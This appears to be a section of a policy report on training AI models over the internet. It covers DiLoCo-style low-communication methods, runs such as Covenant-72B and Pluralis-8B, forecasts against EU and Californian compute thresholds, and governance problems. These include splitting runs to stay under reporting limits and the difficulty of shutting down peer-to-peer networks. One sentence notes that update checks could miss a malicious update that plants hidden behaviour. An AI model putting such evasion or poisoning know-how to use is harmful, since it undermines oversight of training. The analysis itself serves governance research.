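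Carpinito found that an A100 cost about $0.75 an hour on decentralized marketplaces in 2025, compared with $2.50 to $3.00 at Amazon. By November 2026, Akash's average price for the 80-gigabyte version had risen to $1.67, so the discount may have shrunk.

Regulators worry that the same openness helps customers whom a cloud company has good reason to refuse. This matters even at the marketplaces' current size, because one of them might be able to replace the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese institutions. Requiring a passport for every rented gaming card would burden many students and small companies while doing little to prevent large training runs. Checking customers who rent dozens of data center chips would affect far fewer people.

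Privacy technology could make oversight harder. Carpinito describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing its data. According to Own Your Mind, io.net offers them on H100s, H200s and B200s. They give customers a good reason to trust an unknown host with confidential work, but they also prevent the host from checking what the customer is running.

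## What experiments in training over the internet have achieved

To train one large model on GPUs rented from many owners, a customer would need the machines to work together over ordinary internet connections. Standard training methods make that almost impossible.

In data-parallel training, the most common way to use many chips at once, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change the parameter to predict that text better. The groups average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and start the next step. So at every step, each group has to send and receive one number for every parameter in the model. Data centers can do this because their links carry hundreds of gigabits per second.

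Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen on a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32 bits for each number in the gradient:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days per update

The 2 covers sending and receiving. DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates:

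235,000 × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years

Adding machines would not help, because each would still have to exchange the full list. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest model developers could train on such a connection would have about 600 million parameters.

### DiLoCo

Most later experiments build on a method from Douillard, Feng and colleagues' *DiLoCo* (2023), whose authors work at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". Instead of exchanging gradients at every step, each site trains alone for a long time and then reports how far its copy of the model has moved. One round goes as follows:

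1. Each site *i* copies the shared model: θᵢ = θ_old.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own data, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones: Δᵢ = θ_old − θᵢ.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared model: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ).

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. An outer optimizer that only subtracted this average would set the parameter to 0.92. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds falls a little further.

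Their main test trained a model with 150 million parameters at eight sites, with H set to 500. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary training, which synchronized at every step, reached 15.30 with the same amount of data and computation. DiLoCo therefore did slightly better with 500 times fewer exchanges. The researchers got a still better result, 14.72, by processing the same amount of data in eight times as many consecutive steps, but this took eight times as long.

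Increasing the number of steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent, but the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1.

Setting H to 500 cuts the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to about ten. That is still far too long, so later methods also send less data in each exchange.

### Making each exchange smaller

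Quantization stores each number less precisely. Sending 4 bits instead of 32 cuts the traffic to an eighth, which would bring ten years down to about 15 months.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) sends updates as 4-bit numbers and changes when sites send them. In the original method, every site sends its whole update at once while its chips wait. The streaming version divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different steps, which spreads out the traffic. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it a few steps later. Epoch AI estimates that the combined method reduces communication about 100-fold compared with ordinary data-parallel training.

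These techniques can depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried to keep training a 1.5-billion-parameter model while updates were in transit, without dividing the model into fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings that the streaming method's developers had used. Dividing the model into fragments seems to keep the delayed updates from destabilizing it.

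Sparsification sends only the biggest changes. The version with the largest test so far is SparseLoCo, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe with these formulas:

sent = Q(Top-k(β × e + Δ))

e_new = β × e + Δ − sent

Δ is the site's difference from step 3 of DiLoCo, and e stores the changes that the site has not yet sent. Top-k keeps the k largest entries, and Q rounds them to a few bits. Whatever the site leaves out goes back into the store, a technique called error feedback, so a small change that recurs every round accumulates until it is big enough to send. The factor β, set to 0.95, makes old unsent changes fade slowly.

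In the Covenant-72B run, each site sent 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each update was thus about 146 times smaller than a full one at 32 bits.

All these methods require every site to hold the entire model. Training typically takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs over a terabyte, while a good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by splitting the model between machines. One machine holds the first few layers and passes its intermediate results to a machine holding the next few, and gradients return along the same path.

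But the machines then have to exchange data for every small batch rather than waiting hundreds of steps. The startup Pluralis Research makes such frequent exchanges possible by compressing the intermediate results about a hundredfold. Larger models also help, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, which Epoch AI describes as a square-cube law.

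### The cost in model quality

A model trained with infrequent exchanges is often slightly worse than one trained in the ordinary way. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the difference by training models of several sizes with one to eight replicas, copies of the model that trained separately and exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows how far the final loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, was above or below that of ordinary training.

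| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two replicas it disappears. With four replicas, however, it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. That comparison may make DiLoCo look worse than it is, because the researchers tuned the training settings for the smaller models but only predicted them for the 10-billion-parameter model.

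A 1 percent difference in loss is larger than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly as developers add compute. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Going from one replica to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or about 1.024. To win that back, a developer would need a model about 1.28 times as large. The experiments used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size:

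1.28² ≈ 1.6

Epoch AI estimates from the same study that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.5. Eight sites would then achieve about as much as the hardware of five sites in a single cluster. The loss is smaller relative to ordinary training, because DiLoCo with one replica performs slightly better than ordinary training. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the same method gives a factor of about 1.25.

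The penalty also grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI extends the trend to 10,000 nodes and estimates that training would take six times as much compute, though that is a long way to extrapolate from eight nodes. Douillard and colleagues tested 64 sites with their small model, giving each site the same number of steps. The 64 sites used eight times as much compute as eight sites did, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96, so adding sites may achieve very little beyond a certain point.

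Home connections are too slow to train the largest models with DiLoCo alone. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of Llama 3.1 across data centers. Ordinary training needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half of the time. With DiLoCo, exchanging updates only every 300 steps reduced this to 0.7 gigabits per second, which is affordable for a data center but still almost 12 times the 60 megabits per second in Epoch AI's example.

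### Runs with approved participants

Volunteers trained models together before DiLoCo. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early run in which people with consumer hardware finished a job in 22 days that would have taken a server with eight V100 GPUs over three months. The organizers admitted only people on an approved list and assumed that everyone's calculations were correct.

Prime Intellect, a startup, used the same approach to train a much bigger model, INTELLECT-1. It trained the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 sites took part at once, with 112 H100s between them. They used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and reduced each number they exchanged to 8 bits. Sites could join or drop out during the run, but only approved sites could take part, which gave Prime Intellect some protection against sabotage.

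The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes synchronizing, so the chips were computing 82 percent of the time. The resulting model, INTELLECT-1, was weak. According to Lidin and colleagues, it scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which used about 1.4 times as much compute, scored 41.7. The two models scored almost the same on one of the science tests, however. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about equal to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which appeared around the same time and used a similar amount of compute, so training over the internet does not seem to have reduced quality much.

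Consilience, from the startup Nous Research, shows that more compute does not guarantee a better model. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of the 40-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, with about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. This was nearly five times the compute used for INTELLECT-1, yet Consilience did worse on all seven tests and scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing. The sites training it synchronize at every step, but they send only the larger changes and save up the small ones. The poor results may come from this method, from the training data or from other choices. Nous Research admitted only approved participants to the training run.

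### Covenant-72B

The largest of these runs, Covenant-72B, did not require approval. Covenant AI announced the finished model in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about eight times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1, though a twentieth of the European threshold. Covenant AI coordinated the run through the Bittensor blockchain, and participants earned rewards for useful work. At least 70 participants contributed at some point during the run. The system accepted updates from up to 20 of them at a time, and from 16.9 on average.

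Because strangers could join, Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to detect useless or dishonest contributions. A validator tests the model on a small batch of text before and after applying a participant's update, and lowers the participant's score if the update doesn't reduce the error. The validator also checks whether the update helps more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text. If it doesn't, the participant has probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. Because any single test is noisy, the system keeps a running ranking of participants. It also scales their updates so that one huge update cannot dominate the average.

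On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, about seven more than the system used. Covenant AI deliberately kept some participants in reserve to replace any who dropped out, so the gap does not mean that seven were cheating. Gauntlet can miss a malicious update that improves predictions while adding some hidden behavior to the model.

Covenant-72B performed much better than the models from earlier internet runs. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for LLM360 K2, another model of similar size trained in a conventional cluster. It did worse than both on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of everyday reasoning. Llama 2 had about 1.8 times as much training compute, but Covenant-72B was trained on newer and probably better data, including some high-quality text at the end of training. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much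 training over the internet reduced the model's quality. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed using a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

The hardware was far from ordinary. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, among the most powerful chips on the market. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, an announcement from a rival company, puts the cost of such a machine at about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can afford to join. The figures in the paper allow a rough estimate of the total. In each round, a participant processed:

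30 steps × 192 sequences × 2,048 tokens ≈ 11.8 million tokens

A round lasted a little over 21 minutes. With 17 participants, the run would have taken about 80 days without interruptions and cost about $1.6 million at $50 an hour per participant. A conventional cluster of around 170 H100s, working at 40 percent of peak speed, could have done the same computation in the same time.

The internet connections may have been unusual too. Lidin and colleagues report that synchronization took 70 seconds per round, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. They also report that connections were limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent. Even after compression, each update was about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. Downloading 20 of them would take more than ten minutes. The 70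 seconds would make sense if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger. In that case, participants had download speeds of about 4 gigabits per second, which are normal in data centers but rare in homes. If the limits were in megabits, the chips should have been idle around 40 percent of the time.

A regulator would also have had a known company to deal with, because Covenant AI was in charge of the training, even though the run was permissionless and anyone with the right machine could join. Covenant AI designed the scoring system and set the training schedule. Midway through, it extended the schedule because fewer participants had joined than it expected, and it later changed another setting when progress stalled. Participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company that could have closed those accounts.

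### Training on consumer GPUs

Pluralis has come closest to using the hardware people have at home. It trained one model with 8 billion parameters in a decentralized way and another with 7.5 billion through a volunteer network, then ran a larger public experiment, Pluralis-8B, in May and June 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe that experiment in *Agora* (2026).

Training the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens took 40 days and about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Pluralis split the model into seven stages, so each machine held only a part. Contributors supplied 330 machines over the course of the run, most with consumer GPUs, and the operators supplied a few more.

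Machines joined the system 669 times and left 607 times. Separate programs that don't need a GPU sent each batch of text through the seven stages, choosing one machine for each stage. They gave more work to faster machines and bypassed any that had failed. Machines holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their parameters in the background. In tests on a model with a billion parameters, training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others. Quality suffered only when fewer than about 85 percent of machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing ones.

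Pluralis-8B's final loss was close to that of a comparison model trained in the ordinary way. The network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster would have for the same nominal computing power. In absolute terms it was small. It handled about 170,000 tokens per second:

170,000 × 6 × (8.6 × 10^9) ≈ 8.8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

About 22 H100s could do that at 40 percent of their peak speed, which is fewer than three standard eight-GPU servers.

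Every machine in the run had to be admitted by a single program, the Authorizer, although Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless. The Authorizer checked that new machines were running the correct software, assigned them to a stage and limited how quickly they could join. Whoever controls that program could presumably also use it to exclude people. Gauntlet instead evaluates participants by the quality of their work after they join.

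Because the model is split, no contributor ever has all of it, and authorities who seized one person's computer would get only a fragment. Pluralis presents this as a commercial advantage, because contributors could share the income from a model that nobody can copy and give away. However, services hosted by Pluralis saved the model's state during this run, so the company may have been able to assemble the complete model.

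### Reinforcement learning

So far these runs have all been pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better because most of the work is generating attempts. Separate machines can do this without contacting each other, and their copies of the model can be a few updates old.

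INTELLECT-2, the successor to Prime Intellect's first model, used more than 800 nodes in this way. The machines generating attempts did about four times as much computing as those updating the model. Contributors didn't need approval. Prime Intellect checked their work with TOPLOC, which detects whether a machine has run the model it was supposed to.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained. The experiment shows that scattered machines can improve a strong model, but leaves open whether they could have produced it. Prime Intellect went back to centralized hardware for INTELLECT-3, a larger project.

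The table compares the main runs.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites at once |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants, each with eight or more B200s |
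| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 contributor machines, mostly consumer GPUs |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | Not comparable | More than 800 nodes |

### Claims of larger models

Several companies have announced models with more parameters than Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos says that Orion-100B brings distributed pretraining to the scale of a hundred billion parameters. The company criticizes methods that require every participant to hold a full copy of the model, because the participant with the least memory then limits the model's size. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 800 billion tokens to match the compute used for Covenant-72B.

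0G, a blockchain company, promotes DiLoCoX, a training framework that it says works with models of 107 billion parameters. The company itself describes DiLoCoX as a framework and Covenant-72B as a working model that people can download. Running a framework at that size shows that the software can handle the model, but not that the model would perform well after training on a trillion tokens.

There is a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the same part of Bittensor that produced Covenant-72B, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, with every parameter used for every token, would take about 250 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Covenant AI had trouble attracting enough participants for the Covenant-72B run.

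Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed pretraining run over the internet for which the developers have published both parameter and token counts. Pluralis-8B is more recent but used about a sixteenth as much compute.

Some other methods have had only small tests. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, divide a model into blocks, each with its own objective, that machines can train separately, which could greatly reduce communication. But in their shared training test, all six workers ran on a single server with eight A100s, so the test gives little evidence of how the method would perform over slow connections or on strangers' computers.

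### Google's work on splitting training

Large AI companies have their own reasons to reduce communication between chips. In a very large cluster some chip is always failing, and in ordinary training one failure can stop all the other chips. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026) mainly addresses this problem.

It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. As in the streaming version of DiLoCo, learners exchange one fragment of the model at a time, but they no longer have to run at the same speed. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever learners are ready. Once it has fragments from a minimum number of learners, it waits briefly for others if there is time. It then combines the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends out the result. If one learner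 fails, the others continue, and it catches up when it returns.

The researchers simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 2.4 million chips, one would fail about every 13 seconds. Ordinary training spent 40 percent of its time on useful work if it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure, and 18 percent if it could not. Training with 16 learners spent 86 percent of its time on useful work. At 150,000 chips, closer to the size of today's biggest systems, the improvement was smaller, from 88 to 99 percent.

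The experiments trained models on about a thousand chips while simulating the failures of a much larger system. Google reports that these models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones on text and image tasks.

This work could matter more to compute governance than the startups' runs, because Google already has the chips. It gives even a company with no interest in avoiding regulation another reason to divide training among its data centers. But the system relies on accurate reports from the learners. The syncer weights each learner partly by how much text it reports having processed, and a dishonest participant could inflate that number. Google can accept this risk because it owns all the machines.

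## Whether internet training could reach the scale that rules cover

Covenant-72B, the largest model that independent participants have trained over the internet, used about a twentieth as much compute as the European threshold. How long internet training stays below that threshold depends on how fast the runs grow. Epoch AI published a forecast of that growth in December 2025.

### Extrapolating the trend

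The compute behind the largest decentralized runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. The largest runs in data centers were growing about fivefold a year, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI put the gap at about 1,000, taking xAI's Grok 4 as the frontier:

1,000 / 4^5 ≈ 1

That gives five years. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half, which fits a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, internet training would catch up in about 2031.

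The 20-fold annual growth started from a very low base, though. One early volunteer project trained a model with only 72.5 million parameters, and a startup could train one many times larger by renting a few more servers. Covenant-72B cost an estimated $1.6 million to train. Two more years of growth at the same rate would multiply the compute by 400 and raise the cost to $640 million, or $320 million if a dollar bought twice as much computing by then.

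Epoch AI doesn't expect internet training to catch up this decade, but it doubts the supply of hardware more than the algorithms. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the techniques for reducing communication. If its developers had also halved the size of each number and sent only a quarter of them, the same connections could have handled a model eight times as large. Larger models also need more training tokens, so that means about 64 times as much compute. Exchanging updates while the chips keep working might allow another factor of four:

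6 × 10^22 × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is already above the European threshold. Nobody has tested this combination at that scale, and Epoch AI expects some of the techniques to fail.

Large AI companies have little reason to train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centers. That leaves smaller companies, which would have to persuade other people to supply the chips.

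### Where the hardware could come from

Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, is the largest example of people donating computing power. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which Epoch AI multiplies by 100 days:

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

GPT-4 took about that much. But the estimate assumes that volunteers would keep up their peak effort for over three months and that every operation would go into training. The peak came in March 2020, when people rushed to help study the COVID-19 virus. At 40 percent efficiency, the total falls to about 8 × 10^24, just short of the European threshold. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives a peak half as high. Kryś and colleagues warn that the raw count doesn't translate directly to AI, which is a different kind of work.

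Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will buy if they expect to earn money from it. Epoch AI multiplied the network's hashrate by the cost of building mining capacity:

943 EH/s × $30 million per EH/s ≈ $28 billion

The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data center capacity, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Long compares electricity use and estimates that Bitcoin miners drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what 350,000 H100s would need. Neumueller's lower estimate for that year works out to 11 gigawatts, still many times what those H100s would need.

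Miners can count on being paid, however. At $63,000 per bitcoin, the new coins they receive are worth about $10 billion a year. A training network would need to raise similar sums from customers or token buyers, and it's hard to charge for a model like Covenant-72B that anyone can download for free.

The cryptocurrency Pearl suggests that a token can attract GPUs too. Its miners had computing power equivalent to 39,000 H100s, which could have reached the European threshold in about a week if it had all been in one data center. But most of the miners' GPUs were weaker cards on separate connections.

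Epoch AI also considered idle chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025, and the largest data center held less than 2 percent of that. So a small share of the world's chips would be enough for a frontier run if their owners lent them to the same project at the same time. The GPU shortage of 2026 makes such lending less likely.

From Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It says that the current rate of growth could therefore last three to six years. That looks too long:

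log(50) / log(20) ≈ 1.3 years

log(5,000) / log(20) ≈ 2.8 years

Catching up in three to six years would fit a gap that shrinks fourfold a year, but only if the hardware available to these networks also grew fivefold a year. Otherwise a network would reach Bitcoin's size in under three years and have no more hardware to add, with the frontier still about 15 times ahead. This makes Epoch AI's doubts about catching up look stronger.

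### The forecast after a year

Growth in 2026 has been far below 20-fold. Covenant-72B used about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, the largest earlier run. If the old trend had continued, someone would by now have finished a run using about 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

Later runs have been smaller. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter model from September 2026 that trained on 62.4 billion tokens, which comes to about 1 percent of Covenant-72B's compute. Pluralis describes it as a systems test. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training after about two days because of the cost:

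6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^9) = 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B used. The run used 48 A100s in five American data centers and trained about 65 percent as fast as the same chips would have in one place. It was a useful test of the software, but it gives little evidence of how much hardware a network can attract.

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April. By August, its old subnet had released a model with 10 billion parameters, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, despite the plans for a trillion-parameter run. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research describes its switch from a single 40-billion-parameter run to training several models in parallel as moving "from provability to performance".

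The frontier has probably moved much further. Companies rarely publish their training compute, but by Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If fivefold growth has continued since then, the largest run is now around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. Clark notes that Covenant-72B trained on perhaps 160 chips at a time, while frontier models use tens to hundreds of thousands.

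One year is a short test, and a single well-funded run could put internet training back on trend. But the gap is 10,000-fold, so even if 20-fold growth resumed immediately, internet training would not catch up until 2033.

### A fixed threshold is much closer than the frontier

A legal threshold stays fixed unless someone changes it. An internet training run would need only 21 times the compute used for Covenant-72B to reach the European threshold. The table shows how long that growth would take from December 2026 at different rates.

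| Yearly growth of the largest internet run | European threshold (10^25 FLOP) | Californian threshold (10^26 FLOP) | Frontier, growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.0 years | 1.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 5-fold | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | Never |
| 2-fold | 4.4 years | 7.7 years | Never |

Lack of money wouldn't keep internet training from reaching the scale that rules cover. Chips for a run at the European threshold would cost about $19 million at Akash's prices, and Kryś and colleagues estimate that the leading decentralized-training startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. But a startup can usually get a better model for the same money from an ordinary cluster. Prime Intellect, which had hoped to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, used centralized hardware for its largest project.

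The AI Act's duties would still apply to a developer who crossed the threshold this way, but they would be hard to enforce if the authorities didn't know about the run or couldn't find anyone responsible for it. So far, it has been easy to find both the runs and the people responsible, because these projects advertise for participants and have companies behind them. The model might also add little risk, since people can already download Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the threshold.

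Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued in 2024 that thresholds have a problem even without internet training. A fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as compute gets cheaper. Raising it exempts models as capable as those lawmakers once wanted to regulate, because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched the original version on some important benchmarks.

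Epoch AI points out that if enforcement relies on large data centers, it can't reach models small enough for decentralized projects to train over the internet. Those models could grow for years without coming near the frontier.

### One company with many sites

Large AI companies can pay for the chips, but they struggle to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) examines a training run that would need 10 gigawatts, more than the largest American power plant can supply. Despite its title, the paper describes distributed training as this report uses the term, because one company would control all the sites.

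The study picks 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. It imagines a data center near each plant, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. Together they would train a model on 2,000 trillion tokens using about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary data-parallel training, which leaves little time for each exchange:

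2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days / 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

Epoch AI allows about 5 percent of that time, a quarter of a second, for communication. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Sending the gradients for 72 trillion parameters takes roughly another 200 milliseconds if neighboring sites are connected at 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The cable and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. At worst, the run would take 105 days instead of 100.

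OpenAI and Google have already split training runs among sites, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Still, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single site where they can get enough power. More sites mean more permits, more complicated software and more connections that can fail, and a future training method might need faster links than long-distance cables can provide. But grid operators take over 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, so a company that needs 10 gigawatts may have to spread that demand over several sites.

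Splitting a run this way does not hide it. Ten gigawatts over 23 sites is about 435 megawatts each, more than all of Colossus used in March 2025. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) reports a similar argument from the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. Governments can follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Laying the cables between sites is also a major construction project.

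This is a strong argument about who could train a frontier model, but an inspector who knows who owns the chips still doesn't know what they are being used for. At one isolated site, an inspector can count the chips and work out the largest possible training run. If sites are linked, the inspector also has to know which ones are being used to train the same model. If those sites are in different countries, no single government may be able to count all the chips.

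Transformer adds that a shift toward reinforcement learning could weaken the argument, because developers might then manage with smaller buildings and ordinary connections. They would still have to buy or rent the chips.

### Four concerns about governance

Kryś and colleagues describe four ways in which low-communication training could weaken oversight.

Compute structuring, or splitting a run among cloud providers, is the most immediate problem. Hyperdimensional observes that anyone who knows the reporting limit knows exactly how small to make each part. Providers could look for groups of machines that regularly exchange data, but Kryś and colleagues think this would be difficult unless providers share information. Transformer also recommends an information-sharing program. A modeling study by Rahman for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk,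 finds that developers could exceed present thresholds using hardware split into groups too small to require registration, though costs would rise steeply with scale.

Kryś and colleagues also expect powerful models to spread to more people. This would matter most if companies such as Meta stopped publishing their models, because a community could then train its own. It might be easiest to start with reinforcement learning, but the evidence that decentralized reinforcement learning works is mixed. Later benchmarks suggest that INTELLECT-2 performed worse than the model it started from, though the training method may not be the cause. The paper recommends asking how much risk decentralized models add to what people can already do, and does not call for a ban. It says that governments may not need to act if these models stay far behind the frontier and defenses improve.

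Spreading training across many small sites could also make it harder to detect. Ansari warns that frontier training could stop being physically visible within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling. He also cites Mueller's broader objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

The evidence so far is that scale still matters a great deal, and training over the internet doesn't reduce the number of chips a model needs. Mueller's objection is therefore weaker than it would be if any collection of computers could train any model. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead, since they can also adopt any method that the startups invent. But detection may already be unrealistic for models far below the frontier, such as Covenant-72B, which needed about as many chips as 20 standard servers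 hold.

Their remaining concern is whether a model can be shut down. A published model is hard to recall, but anyone serving it to many users still needs a data center, which authorities can find. A true peer-to-peer network would coordinate itself and replace machines that drop out, so there would be nobody authorities could order to shut it down.

### Could anyone switch it off?

Alexander Long of Pluralis, one of the startups trying to build such networks, calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main new risk of training models collectively. A data center's managers can cut its power, but a collectively run model keeps working as long as enough machines remain to hold all its parts. Participants lose income if they leave, and a capable model might persuade more people to join.

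Long suggests that in an emergency, a government or other outsider could sabotage training by submitting bad updates. This could work on networks that check participants' work only occasionally and require a deposit that cheaters lose, if the saboteur is willing to lose many deposits. But sabotage stops being an option as networks get better at detecting bad work, which they need to do for their own protection. Long thinks disrupting the physical communication network might then be the only way to intervene.

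He nevertheless argues that collective training would reduce risk overall. Everyone could see the training data and methods, which companies keep secret. Developers would have less reason to race if pooling their chips gave them a better model than any of them could train alone. And because each participant would hold only pieces of the model, no single person could take a copy and remove its safeguards. Pluralis' *A Third Path Protocol Learning* calls models split up this way "unmaterializable".

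Openness about data and methods would help outside researchers, though it wouldn't reveal everything about how the finished model behaves. The argument about racing is weaker because it assumes that a network could gather more compute than the leading companies, and none has come close. Splitting up the model prevents a criminal from copying it, but it would also prevent a safety inspector from examining a full copy without the network's cooperation. Long's company has a commercial reason to favor this design.

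Real networks are still much less decentralized than either side of this argument supposes. At one point during the Pluralis-8B run, the project's public dashboard showed Pluralis supplying 92 percent of the computing power and outside contributors the rest. The company could have stopped most of the work that day by switching off its own machines, even if volunteers owned most of the machines that took part over the whole run.

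Bittensor's members disagree about who controls their network. When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, its founder accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of asserting authority over the subnet that had trained Covenant-72B, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*. If the accusation is right, someone was in a position to interfere with the network behind the largest permissionless training run, and a regulator could have contacted that person.

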